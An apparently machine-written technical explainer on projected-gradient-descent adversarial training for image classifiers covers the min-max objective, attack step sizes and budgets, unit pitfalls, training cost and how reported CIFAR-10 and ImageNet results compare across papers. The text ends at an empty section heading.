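# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent: the standard recipe and how well its results reproduce

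## What adversarial training does and what its scores mean

Adversarial training is a way to train a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not change its answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. For every training image, the method first searches for a slight change to the pixels that makes the network's answer as wrong as possible, then adjusts the network to give the correct label for the altered picture. The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), hence the name PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proven resilient, but notes that the network usually loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures and that the repeated searches make training computationally demanding.

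### Adversarial examples and the attacker

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a deep network misclassify it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data.

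*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why changes too small to notice can have such an effect. Consider a unit that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The total shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to make them vulnerable, and it uses this idea to build a one-step attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, with respect to every pixel value, then moves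 each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Against one network for handwritten digits, it produced an error rate of 89.4%.

Random noise of the same size does much less harm, because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. Training on it also gives little protection against attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM-attacked digits equal weight in training, the error rate on attacked digits fell to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise instead, the error rate stayed at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training has to include the harmful changes themselves, so adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop.

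A claim of robustness must limit how much the attacker can change an image, because an unlimited attacker could replace it with a different one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, researchers mostly use the ℓ∞ limit, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value of any pixel. The number ε is called the perturbation budget. Its usual value is 8/255, or 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale of digital images, which is about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same limit as ε = 8 and others as 0.031. The attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to ε at once. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the ℓ∞ limit as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and left richer notions of similarity to later work. A score under this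 limit does not measure robustness to other changes, such as rotating the image or putting a sticker on a road sign.

Researchers also assume a white-box attacker, which NIST defines as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. This attacker can compute exact gradients through the network, as PGD requires. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to test the worst case.

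Two percentages describe a trained classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising the term "robust accuracy" for accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed number of steps, and cautions that the result is particularly sensitive to how the evaluator configures the attack. PGD-20 is a PGD attack with 20 steps. Newer papers often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a standard test. Some report errors instead of accuracies, so a robust error of 45% is a robust accuracy of 55%.

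### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. E is the average over the images that the classifier might meet. For one image and fixed weights, the inner maximization finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization finds the weights that make the average of these highest losses as low as possible. A training program has only a finite set of images, so it uses a sum over those instead. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter,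 2020) writes the objective this way.

The maximisation inside the brackets is the inner attack, and the minimisation over weights is the outer training. FGSM attempts the inner problem in one step. PGD attempts it more thoroughly, taking several smaller steps and projecting the result back into the budget after each.

If the true worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no change within the budget can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below log 2 (about 0.69) is enough, because the correct label then keeps more than half of the probability. Achieving a low worst-case loss is a stronger aim than resisting one known attack, but nobody can compute that loss exactly for a large network.

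### Why attack first and update the weights afterwards

Each step of PGD-AT takes a batch of training images and runs PGD on each one while holding the weights fixed. It then computes the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This update treats the altered images as fixed, like ordinary training data. That needs some justification, because the worst change to an image depends on the weights and may be different after they move.

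Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, supplies the justification. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. Suppose that the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights, and that a single change δ* is the worst. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the plain loss at the worst-case image. Changes in δ* as the weights change have no first-order effect on the loss, so the program can treat δ* as fixed when it computes the gradient.

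Real networks break these conditions. Most use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, so they have no derivative at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that the points without a derivative form a set of measure zero, which training will never hit in practice. PGD also finds only an approximate, local maximum. They argued that the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to the region where that local maximum is the highest point. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, and justifies the method by its good results. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is more cautious, warning that a badly suboptimal attack can produce a misleading update and that practitioners generally stop the attack early.

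The requirement of a single worst change has caused more trouble. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser, even one of several, gives a direction of descent. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false. The original proof establishes that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient. Training requires the loss to fall when the weights move the opposite way, but a different change to the image can then become the worst one and keep the loss from falling.

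Cevher, a co-author of the correction, gives a short counterexample to the corollary in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1, and start at θ = 0. Every δ gives the same loss, so all of them tie for worst. If we pick δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update pushes θ below zero. This increases the worst-case loss, which is |θ|. The example starts at the minimum, so no other direction would have done better, but it still refutes the corollary. Ties or near-ties are normal: the slides also report that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly different changes to the same image.

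Latorre and colleagues derived a corrected update direction from the theorem. They report that on CIFAR-10 it made robustness rise faster early in training, but only in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using the mean and variance of the current batch. Plain PGD training still performed better on the usual networks, which have ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they wrote that current theory cannot explain why. The case for attacking first and updating afterwards therefore rests mostly on empirical observations, such as Mądry and colleagues' finding that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

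### How well PGD solves the inner problem

The loss, as a function of the pixels, has many separate peaks, and PGD's starting point determines which one it climbs. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, and were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

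The runs ended at more than one peak. In related measurements, the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region, and they lay in directions nearly at right angles to each other. So an image has a great many harmful changes of about equal strength, and it hardly matters for training which of them PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would find significantly better peaks, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

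Ten images are little evidence for that, and the experiment compares PGD runs only with other PGD runs. Mądry and colleagues noted that it does not rule out isolated peaks with much higher loss. Each PGD run gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so robust accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. PGD therefore does not certify robustness, which would require a proof that no allowed change alters the model's answer. Other methods can produce such proofs, but Rice and colleagues note that these methods do not always scale to large convolutional networks.

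Cevher also objects that PGD maximises cross-entropy, while the score counts misclassified images. Cross-entropy is only an upper bound on that count. Lowering it helps the defender because the errors must stay below it, but an attacker who raises it won't necessarily cause more errors.

A public contest gives some idea of the size of the gap. In *cifar10 challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited outsiders to attack a PGD-trained network, and later released its weights. PGD-20 reduced the network's accuracy to 47.04%. Ten random restarts of the same attack reduced it to 45.21%, and the best white-box attack on the leaderboard, from August 2018, reduced it to 44.71%. Restarts lowered accuracy by almost two points despite the tight clustering of losses, presumably because some images lie so near the boundary between two labels that a tiny difference in loss decides whether the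 attack succeeds. Two points matter little in judging whether PGD is good enough to train with, but they matter when papers rank defences by differences of one point.

### CIFAR-10 and the usual networks

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and frogs, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. Researchers mostly train residual networks on it. These consist of blocks, each with a shortcut that adds the block's input to the output of its layers.

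PreActResNet-18, the usual small model, has 18 layers. "PreAct" is short for pre-activation, which means that batch normalisation and the ReLU come before each convolution (a layer of small sliding filters). In the original residual network they came after it. WideResNets, the usual large models, keep the pre-activation order (*CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, 2018) and have many more filters in each layer. A name of the form WRN-d-w gives the depth d and the width factor w. The network has three groups of n blocks, with two convolutions per block and a total depth of 6n + 4, according to *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019). WRN-34-10 therefore has five blocks per group and ten times the basic width. The slightly shallower WRN-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, according to *Data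 augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018).

Weight decay, a setting in nearly every training recipe, is a penalty on the squared size of the weights that pulls them towards zero.

TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into the error on clean images and a boundary error, which comes from images that the network classifies correctly until an allowed change pushes them across a decision boundary. TRADES trains on the clean loss plus a penalty for differing predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image. The weight on this penalty sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

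### The original CIFAR-10 result

Mądry and colleagues trained a residual network ten times the standard width on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and an inner attack of seven PGD steps of size 2/255. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on clean images and on FGSM examples. The table gives accuracy on all 10,000 test images against a white-box attacker with the same budget.

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
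|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM-attacked | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-attacked | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked images correctly, which was better than its accuracy on clean images, but it got none right under PGD. Testing it with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its robustness. Mądry and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, because a one-step attack produces such a restricted set of examples that the network can fit those alone.

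PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, to 87.3%, and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 3.5% to 45.8%. Accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows about the network. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy and applied the altered images to the PGD-trained network, accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for the white-box attack. The clean, PGD-7 and PGD-20 figures all come from the same weights, so the drop from 50.0% under PGD-7 to 45.8% under PGD-20 is due entirely to the thirteen extra attack steps at test time.

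## Writing the attack: budget, steps, step size and starting point

A PGD attack has four settings: the budget ε, the number of steps K, the step size α, and the starting point of the search. Changing the number of steps alone can shift robust accuracy by several percentage points, so "PGD attack" means little without these settings. Papers usually give the first three, in varying units, but often specify the starting point only in the code.

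### The training step in pseudocode

The listing below covers one epoch, which is one pass through the training images. The network is f, its weights are θ, and colour values run from 0 to 1. The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the weights.

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← a uniform random number in [−ε, ε] for every colour value
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat K times:
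        loss ← cross-entropy of f(x + δ) against y
        g ← gradient of loss with respect to δ
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    loss ← cross-entropy of f(x + δ) against y, δ held constant
    θ ← θ − η · gradient of loss with respect to θ
```

Inside the loop, the program runs the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient for the pixels, and leaves the weights alone. The function clip(v, a, b) raises anything below a to a and lowers anything above b to b. Clipping δ to ±ε enforces the budget. Clipping x + δ to the range from 0 to 1 rules out colours that no image file can hold. Together the two clips are the "projection" in the attack's name, and their order makes no difference, because both ranges contain the original value. After K rounds the program updates the weights once, treating δ as fixed data, as Danskin's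 theorem suggests. (Code bases also differ in whether batch normalisation runs in training or evaluation mode during the loop.)

In symbols, one attack step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π stands for the projection. The formula in Mądry and colleagues' paper has plain x inside the gradient instead of xₜ. Taken literally, that would reuse the clean image's gradient at every step and push each pixel along a straight line. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, write the gradient at the current altered image, which is what the attack needs.

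Each PGD step uses only the sign of the gradient, for the same reason FGSM does, but with a smaller step size. To a first approximation, the loss rises most when every value moves by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign. An ℓ∞ budget limits each of the 3,072 values separately, so moving the less sensitive ones by a smaller amount would not let the others move further.

Mądry and colleagues also used the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. Raw gradients vary widely in size. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1, where p is the probability that the network gives that label. At p = 0.999 this is a thousandth of its size when p is near zero, so a raw-gradient step that suited a badly classified image would barely move a confidently classified one. Averaging the loss over a batch of 128 images shrinks each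 image's gradient by another factor of 128. Taking the sign removes both effects, so α sets the step directly in brightness levels.

The listing draws only one random start per image. Evaluators often run an attack from several starts and count an image as robust only if every run fails. Pang and colleagues used five restarts for evaluation and none for training. Mądry and colleagues point out that training can do without restarts because each image gets a new start in each epoch. Over 200 epochs, a common length, each image gets 200 starts. Using five restarts in every batch would multiply the attack's computation by five, for little gain when different starts lead to similar losses.

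### One pixel on the 0-to-255 scale

With ε = 8, the attack may move a single colour value of 100 anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 92.7 and a higher value raises the loss throughout, the first step of α = 2 takes it to 94.7, the second to 96.7, and the seventh to 106.7. An eighth would take it to 108.7, and the clip would bring it back to 108.

The whole interval is 16 levels wide, so crossing it takes eight steps. Seven steps cover only 14 levels, so any value that starts below 94 ends short of 108, even if the gradient never changes sign. With uniform starts, this happens to one value in eight. Ten steps are enough to cross from the worst start even if one goes in the wrong direction, since nine steps up and one down make a net 16 levels.

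Pixel values near the ends of the scale can change less. A value of 3 can go down only to 0 but up to 11, and a pure white 255 can only get darker.

The ratio Kα/ε is the total distance the attack can travel, in units of the budget. It must be at least 2 for every start to be able to reach either edge. Below 2, a share 1 − Kα/2ε of uniformly started values cannot reach the far edge, and the average shortfall over all values is (2 − Kα/ε)²/4 of the budget. Seven steps of 2 give a ratio of 1.75 and an average shortfall of 1.6%. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the seven-step attack would lose less than 2% of the achievable rise. But the loss is not linear, and gradient signs change as thousands of pixels move together, so the lack of spare steps probably matters more than the shortfall itself.

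Mądry and colleagues' attack on MNIST took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, so the steps could cover 1.33 times the budget. By the same formula, a third of mid-grey values would fail to reach the far edge of the budget. But most MNIST pixels are pure black and can only get brighter, so they have at most 0.3 to cross, which takes at most 30 steps.

A common rule of thumb, α = 2.5ε/K, keeps the ratio Kα/ε at 2.5 for any number of steps K. With ε = 8, it gives a step size of 2.86 for seven steps, 2 for ten and 0.8 for twenty-five. With a much higher ratio, the attack can still reach the edges, but its search may be coarse. Once a value has touched an edge, all its later positions are a whole number of steps from that edge. With α = 2 and ε = 8, there are only nine such positions. Smaller steps make the search finer, but the attack then requires more of them.

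### Settings in use from 2017 to 2026

Ten steps of 2/255 have been a standard choice on CIFAR-10 since about 2020. Pang and colleagues used them in their comparison of training settings, as did Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. When Liu and colleagues changed the budget ε, they kept ten steps and set the step size α to ε/4, so the steps still added up to 2.5 times the budget. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still used ten steps of 2/255 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

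The seven-step attack is also still in use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses seven steps of ε/5, or 1.6/255, for training. The ratio of total step length to ε is 1.4, lower than in the original CIFAR-10 attack from 2017.

The last column of the table gives the share of values that could not reach the far edge from a uniform start, ignoring the ends of the colour scale.

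| Source | Images | ε | K | α | Kα/ε | Fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.33 | 33% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 | 2/255 | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 2.5 | none |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 2.5 | none |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | SVHN | 0.02 | 10 | 0.005 | 2.5 | none |
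| Crawford and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 8/255 | 7 | 1.6/255 | 1.4 | 30% |
| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 2.5 | none |

These are training attacks, and the same papers may use different attacks for testing. Crawford and colleagues, for example, tested with 100 steps of size ε/10, which add up to 10ε.

Not every paper gives enough detail to rebuild its attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes its PGD-AT baseline as a ten-step attack within 8/255 that strictly follows the original implementation. It gives a step size of 2/255 for its 20-step test attack but none for training. Because the original attack took seven steps rather than ten, anyone rerunning the baseline has to guess the training step size.

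Budgets vary more than the CIFAR rows suggest. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Liu and colleagues allowed 0.02, which is 5.1/255, while Crawford and colleagues allowed 8/255. Robust accuracies from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable, although both are for SVHN under PGD. On ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories, 4/255 is usual. Luo and colleagues trained on it with only two PGD steps and tested mostly at 4/255. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports its main MNIST result at 0.20 instead of the usual 0.3.

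Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier could be robust at such a budget. They mention this because an earlier paper, which tested only with FGSM, had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. They also found that their own networks did at least as well at smaller budgets as at the training budget, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, so robust accuracy at one budget is little evidence of robustness at larger ones.

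Some recipes raise the budget ε gradually at the start of training. Pang and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18, raising ε from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, and got 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using the full budget from the first epoch gave 48.51%, so the gradual increase seems safe to leave out.

Other papers limit the Euclidean length of the change, written ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is then 128/255, or about 0.5, and Liu and colleagues also tried 0.75 and 1. This is a much larger number than 8/255, but it limits the change to the whole image rather than to each colour value separately. The attacker can change one colour value by 128 levels, or all 3,072 by about 2.3 levels each. Because the budget covers all the values together, the sign step no longer suits the problem.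 The attack instead divides the gradient by its own length, moves a distance α in that direction, and shrinks δ back to length ε if it is longer than that.

### Units and input scaling

The standard budget is written in different ways, which can lead to mistakes. Mixing up the pixel scales gives obviously wrong results, because a budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker replace the image entirely, and a budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 255 allows almost no change.

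Rounding is harder to notice. The standard budget of 8/255 is about 0.03137, so rounding it to 0.031 makes it about 1% smaller, or 7.9/255. The TRADES code uses this rounded budget with a step size of 0.007, or 1.8/255 rather than 2/255. Ten such steps add up to 2.26 times the budget, which is still enough to cross the interval.

Pang and colleagues trained TRADES networks under both budgets. For a WRN-34-10 with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and batch normalisation in evaluation mode during the attack, accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.64% at 0.031 and 53.80% at 8/255. This gap of 0.84 points would be enough to reorder many rankings, but the smaller budget probably explains only part of it. An attack with the full budget of 8 brightness levels lowers this network's accuracy by about 31 points, or roughly 4 points per level. The two budgets differ by about a tenth of a level, which should therefore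 account for about 0.4 points of the gap.

Their other results also suggest a smaller effect. Across the seven configurations they trained under both budgets, the difference ranges from −0.32 to +0.84 points and averages +0.27. In one configuration the larger budget gave the better score, which a change of budget alone cannot explain. Clean accuracy differs in six of the seven pairs, so these are separately trained networks, and the differences in score include chance variation between training runs as well as the effect of the budget. A comparison should still use one budget throughout, since the correction takes no extra effort.

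Input normalisation can cause a large error in the attack budget. Many programs subtract a mean μ from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation σ before passing the image to the network. If the attack works on these normalised values, the budget ε and step size α must also be divided by σ, and the valid range becomes (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ for each channel. On CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.25, so applying 8/255 directly to normalised values allows a change of only about 2/255 in the original pixels. This is a quarter of the intended budget, and the network will look far more robust than it is.

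Making normalisation the first layer of the network is safer, because the attack then works on ordinary pixel values and the gradient passes through the scaling automatically. This is nearly essential for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, because they standardised each image separately and no single rescaled ε would be right for all images.

Converting the attacked images back to the 0-to-255 scale and printing the largest change in any value catches most of these mistakes. After ten steps, at least one value in a batch will almost certainly have changed by the full budget, so the result should be 8.0. A result of 7.9 indicates the rounded budget, and one near 2 suggests that someone forgot to rescale ε for normalised inputs.

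### Where the attack starts

The listing starts from uniform noise across the whole budget, which Pang and colleagues also found in Rice and colleagues' code. The alternative is to start from the clean image, with δ = 0. Every value is then 8 levels from either edge and can reach it in four steps of 2, so a seven-step attack has three steps to spare. But the result is always the same for a given image and weights. A uniform start makes some values travel further, but it gives the network different altered images to learn from.

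The inner attack in TRADES cannot start from the clean image. It maximises the difference between the network's predictions on the clean and altered images, and when the two images are identical, that difference is zero, its lowest possible value. The gradient there is also zero, and because the attack steps according to the gradient's sign, it never moves. TRADES avoids this by adding a little Gaussian noise to the clean image before the first step.

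Pang and colleagues write this start as N(0, αI), where α would normally be the variance. If α were also the TRADES step size of 0.007, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.084, or 21 levels, far outside the budget. The released TRADES code instead uses a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a level, so its attack starts almost at the clean image.

Other methods use different starting points. In experiments on reducing the computation needed for training, Liu and colleagues started from the change stored for the same image in an earlier epoch and took a single step of 4/255. That step covers only half the budget, but the changes build up from epoch to epoch. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir started their own method from noise unrelated to the image and needed 100 steps to turn it into an adversarial example.

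The choice between uniform and Gaussian starting noise probably matters little for ordinary PGD-AT. Pang and colleagues report that the settings of TRADES and of Rice and colleagues lead to robust accuracies about 5 points apart, but those settings also differ in weight decay and normalisation mode, and Pang and colleagues did not test the starting noise separately. Changing weight decay alone moved accuracy under PGD-10 by 4.5 points on a WRN-34-10, which suggests that the noise accounts for little of the gap. Mądry and colleagues also found that final losses cluster tightly across random starts, which is further evidence that theChoice of starting noise has little effect.

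## Choosing how many attack steps to pay for

Of the attack's settings, only the number of steps K changes how long training takes. Each attack step runs the network forwards and backwards once, and the weight update needs one more such pass. Ordinary training needs only the update, so an epoch of PGD-AT costs about K + 1 times as much as an ordinary epoch: 8 times for seven steps and 11 times for ten. (The true figure can be somewhat lower, because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights and a program can skip computing them.)

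Measured times agree with this count. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports times for a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. An epoch took 104.94 seconds with a seven-step attack, 25.36 seconds with a one-step attack, and 13.08 seconds with "free" adversarial training, which uses one backward pass to update both the pixels and the weights. Free training needs the same computation per epoch as ordinary training, so the count predicts a ratio of 8 to 2 to 1. The measured ratio is 8.0 to 1.9 to 1. At the same speed, ten steps would take about 144 seconds per epoch, so 200 epochs would take eight hours, compared with 44 minutes for ordinary training.

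Larger networks take far longer to train. On the same card, Mądry and colleagues' original code, also with seven steps, took 1,456 seconds per epoch, or 83 hours for the full run. Its network is much wider, and Wong and colleagues also sped up their own runs with half-precision arithmetic. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports training a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs with ten steps in about an hour and a half, but on 32 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips.

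A method with faster epochs can take just as long to train if it needs more of them. To reach 45% robust accuracy, free training needed 80 epochs and seven-step training needed 10, and each took about 17.5 minutes in total.

### What extra steps buy

Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with the number of attack steps, K, ranging from 1 to 16. They set the step size α to 1.25ε/K or 0.007, whichever was larger. The robust accuracies below come from a strong combination of attacks that gave scores within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's on two published networks. The third column shows the combined length of the attack's steps as a multiple of ε, and the fourth shows the compute used relative to ordinary training.

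| K | α | Kα/ε | Cost | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 1.25 | 2 | 70.31% | 33.48% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 1.25 | 3 | 87.84% | 47.75% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 1.25 | 5 | 87.98% | 47.91% |
| 8 | 0.007 | 1.79 | 9 | 86.32% | 50.05% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 2.23 | 11 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 16 | 0.007 | 3.57 | 17 | 85.90% | 51.31% |

Going from 4 steps to 8 adds 2.14 points of robust accuracy according to these figures, although the paper's text gives the gain as 2.59. Going from 8 to 10 adds 0.75 points, and going from 10 to 16 adds 0.51 but takes 55% more training compute. This last gain is also not much larger than the variation between runs. Ten runs of the ten-step setting varied by ±0.23 points, and each of the other rows reports the better of only two runs. However, the gains were similar when Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 extra images to the training set (2.44, 0.48 and 0.46 points),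 so the trend is probably real.

The total distance the attack can travel also changes across the table, so the table does not isolate the effect of the number of steps. With up to four steps, the attack can travel 1.25 times the budget, so 37.5% of colour values cannot reach the far edge from a uniform start. That share falls to 11% with eight steps and zero with ten. Some of the improvement between four and ten steps may therefore come from the longer travel, which a larger α would have provided without extra steps. Between two and four steps, where the travel distance stays the same, doubling the number of steps added only 0.16 points without the extra images, but 1.56 points with them.

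The paper also gives inconsistent values for α, with 2/255 (0.0078) in its description of the standard setup and 0.007 in the table for what appears to be the same ten-step baseline. The difference is unlikely to matter much here, because both values let the attack cross the whole interval.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, varied the number of attack steps used in training a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They tested the networks with a 2,000-step attack that pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong label, which is easier to resist than an attack that may aim for any wrong label. When the training attack was shortened, networks trained only on attacked images, as in PGD-AT, lost little robustness, while networks trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images lost all of it.

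| Training steps | Attacked images only | Clean and attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% |

For PGD-AT, cutting the attack from 30 steps to 5 reduced the number of passes from 31 to 6, lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points and raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 67.0%. These runs also do more than the CIFAR-10 runs to separate the effect of step count from that of the distance the attack can move. Xie and Yuille raised the step size α to 2 levels for 10 steps and 4 levels for 5, so the attacks with 5, 10 and 20 steps can all move 20 levels. Among these three, robust accuracy still rises by 2.3 points from 5 steps to 20.

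They attribute the collapse in the mixed column to batch normalisation, which computes a single mean and variance across clean and attacked images even though the two have quite different statistics. When they gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers, mixed training with five steps kept 31.2%. They also note that mixed training, despite failing here on ImageNet, can work on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 or at a budget of 8/255.

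A weak test would have hidden the problem. The mixed network trained with ten steps scored 56.6% under PGD-10 but 3.2% under the 2,000-step attack. Its PGD-10 score was higher than that of any ResNet-152 trained on attacked images alone. This is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients mislead a short attack and the apparent robustness disappears under a longer one. Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven steps often causes gradient masking unless the trainer takes special care.

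The number of steps can also explain why a replication fails. Xie and Yuille reimplemented adversarial logit pairing, a method that trains on clean and adversarial images and penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two. With the original ten-step attack, accuracy stayed between 0.7% and 3.3% as they changed the optimiser, learning rate, network depth, starting point and number of processors. Switching to 30 steps raised accuracy to 23.0%.

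### When the step is too small

Extra steps are wasted if α is so small that the attack never reaches the edge of the budget. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) had this problem in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* when they attacked a small network that detects intrusions from tables of network-traffic data. Their ten-step PGD attack did less damage than one-step FGSM, although PGD is supposed to be stronger. They then varied α and computed the network's average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

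| Attack | α | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.674 |

PGD overtook FGSM only at α = 0.05. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the way steps interact with the projection on normalised tabular data, but their explanation mistakenly treats ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30 rather than 0.10. A simpler explanation is that at α = 0.01 PGD could use only a third of the largest budget, while FGSM used all of it. At α = 0.02 PGD could use two thirds, and at α = 0.05 it could use the full budget in fewer than ten steps.

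For images, ten steps of 0.5/255 move a colour value by at most 5 levels, so an attack from a clean start can't reach the limit of 8. A network trained this way would in effect learn to resist smaller perturbations. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend α = ε/K, which is just enough to reach the limit from a clean start if the gradient never changes sign. From a uniform start, half of all values would still fall short of the limit they are moving toward.

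### Training with a slightly larger budget

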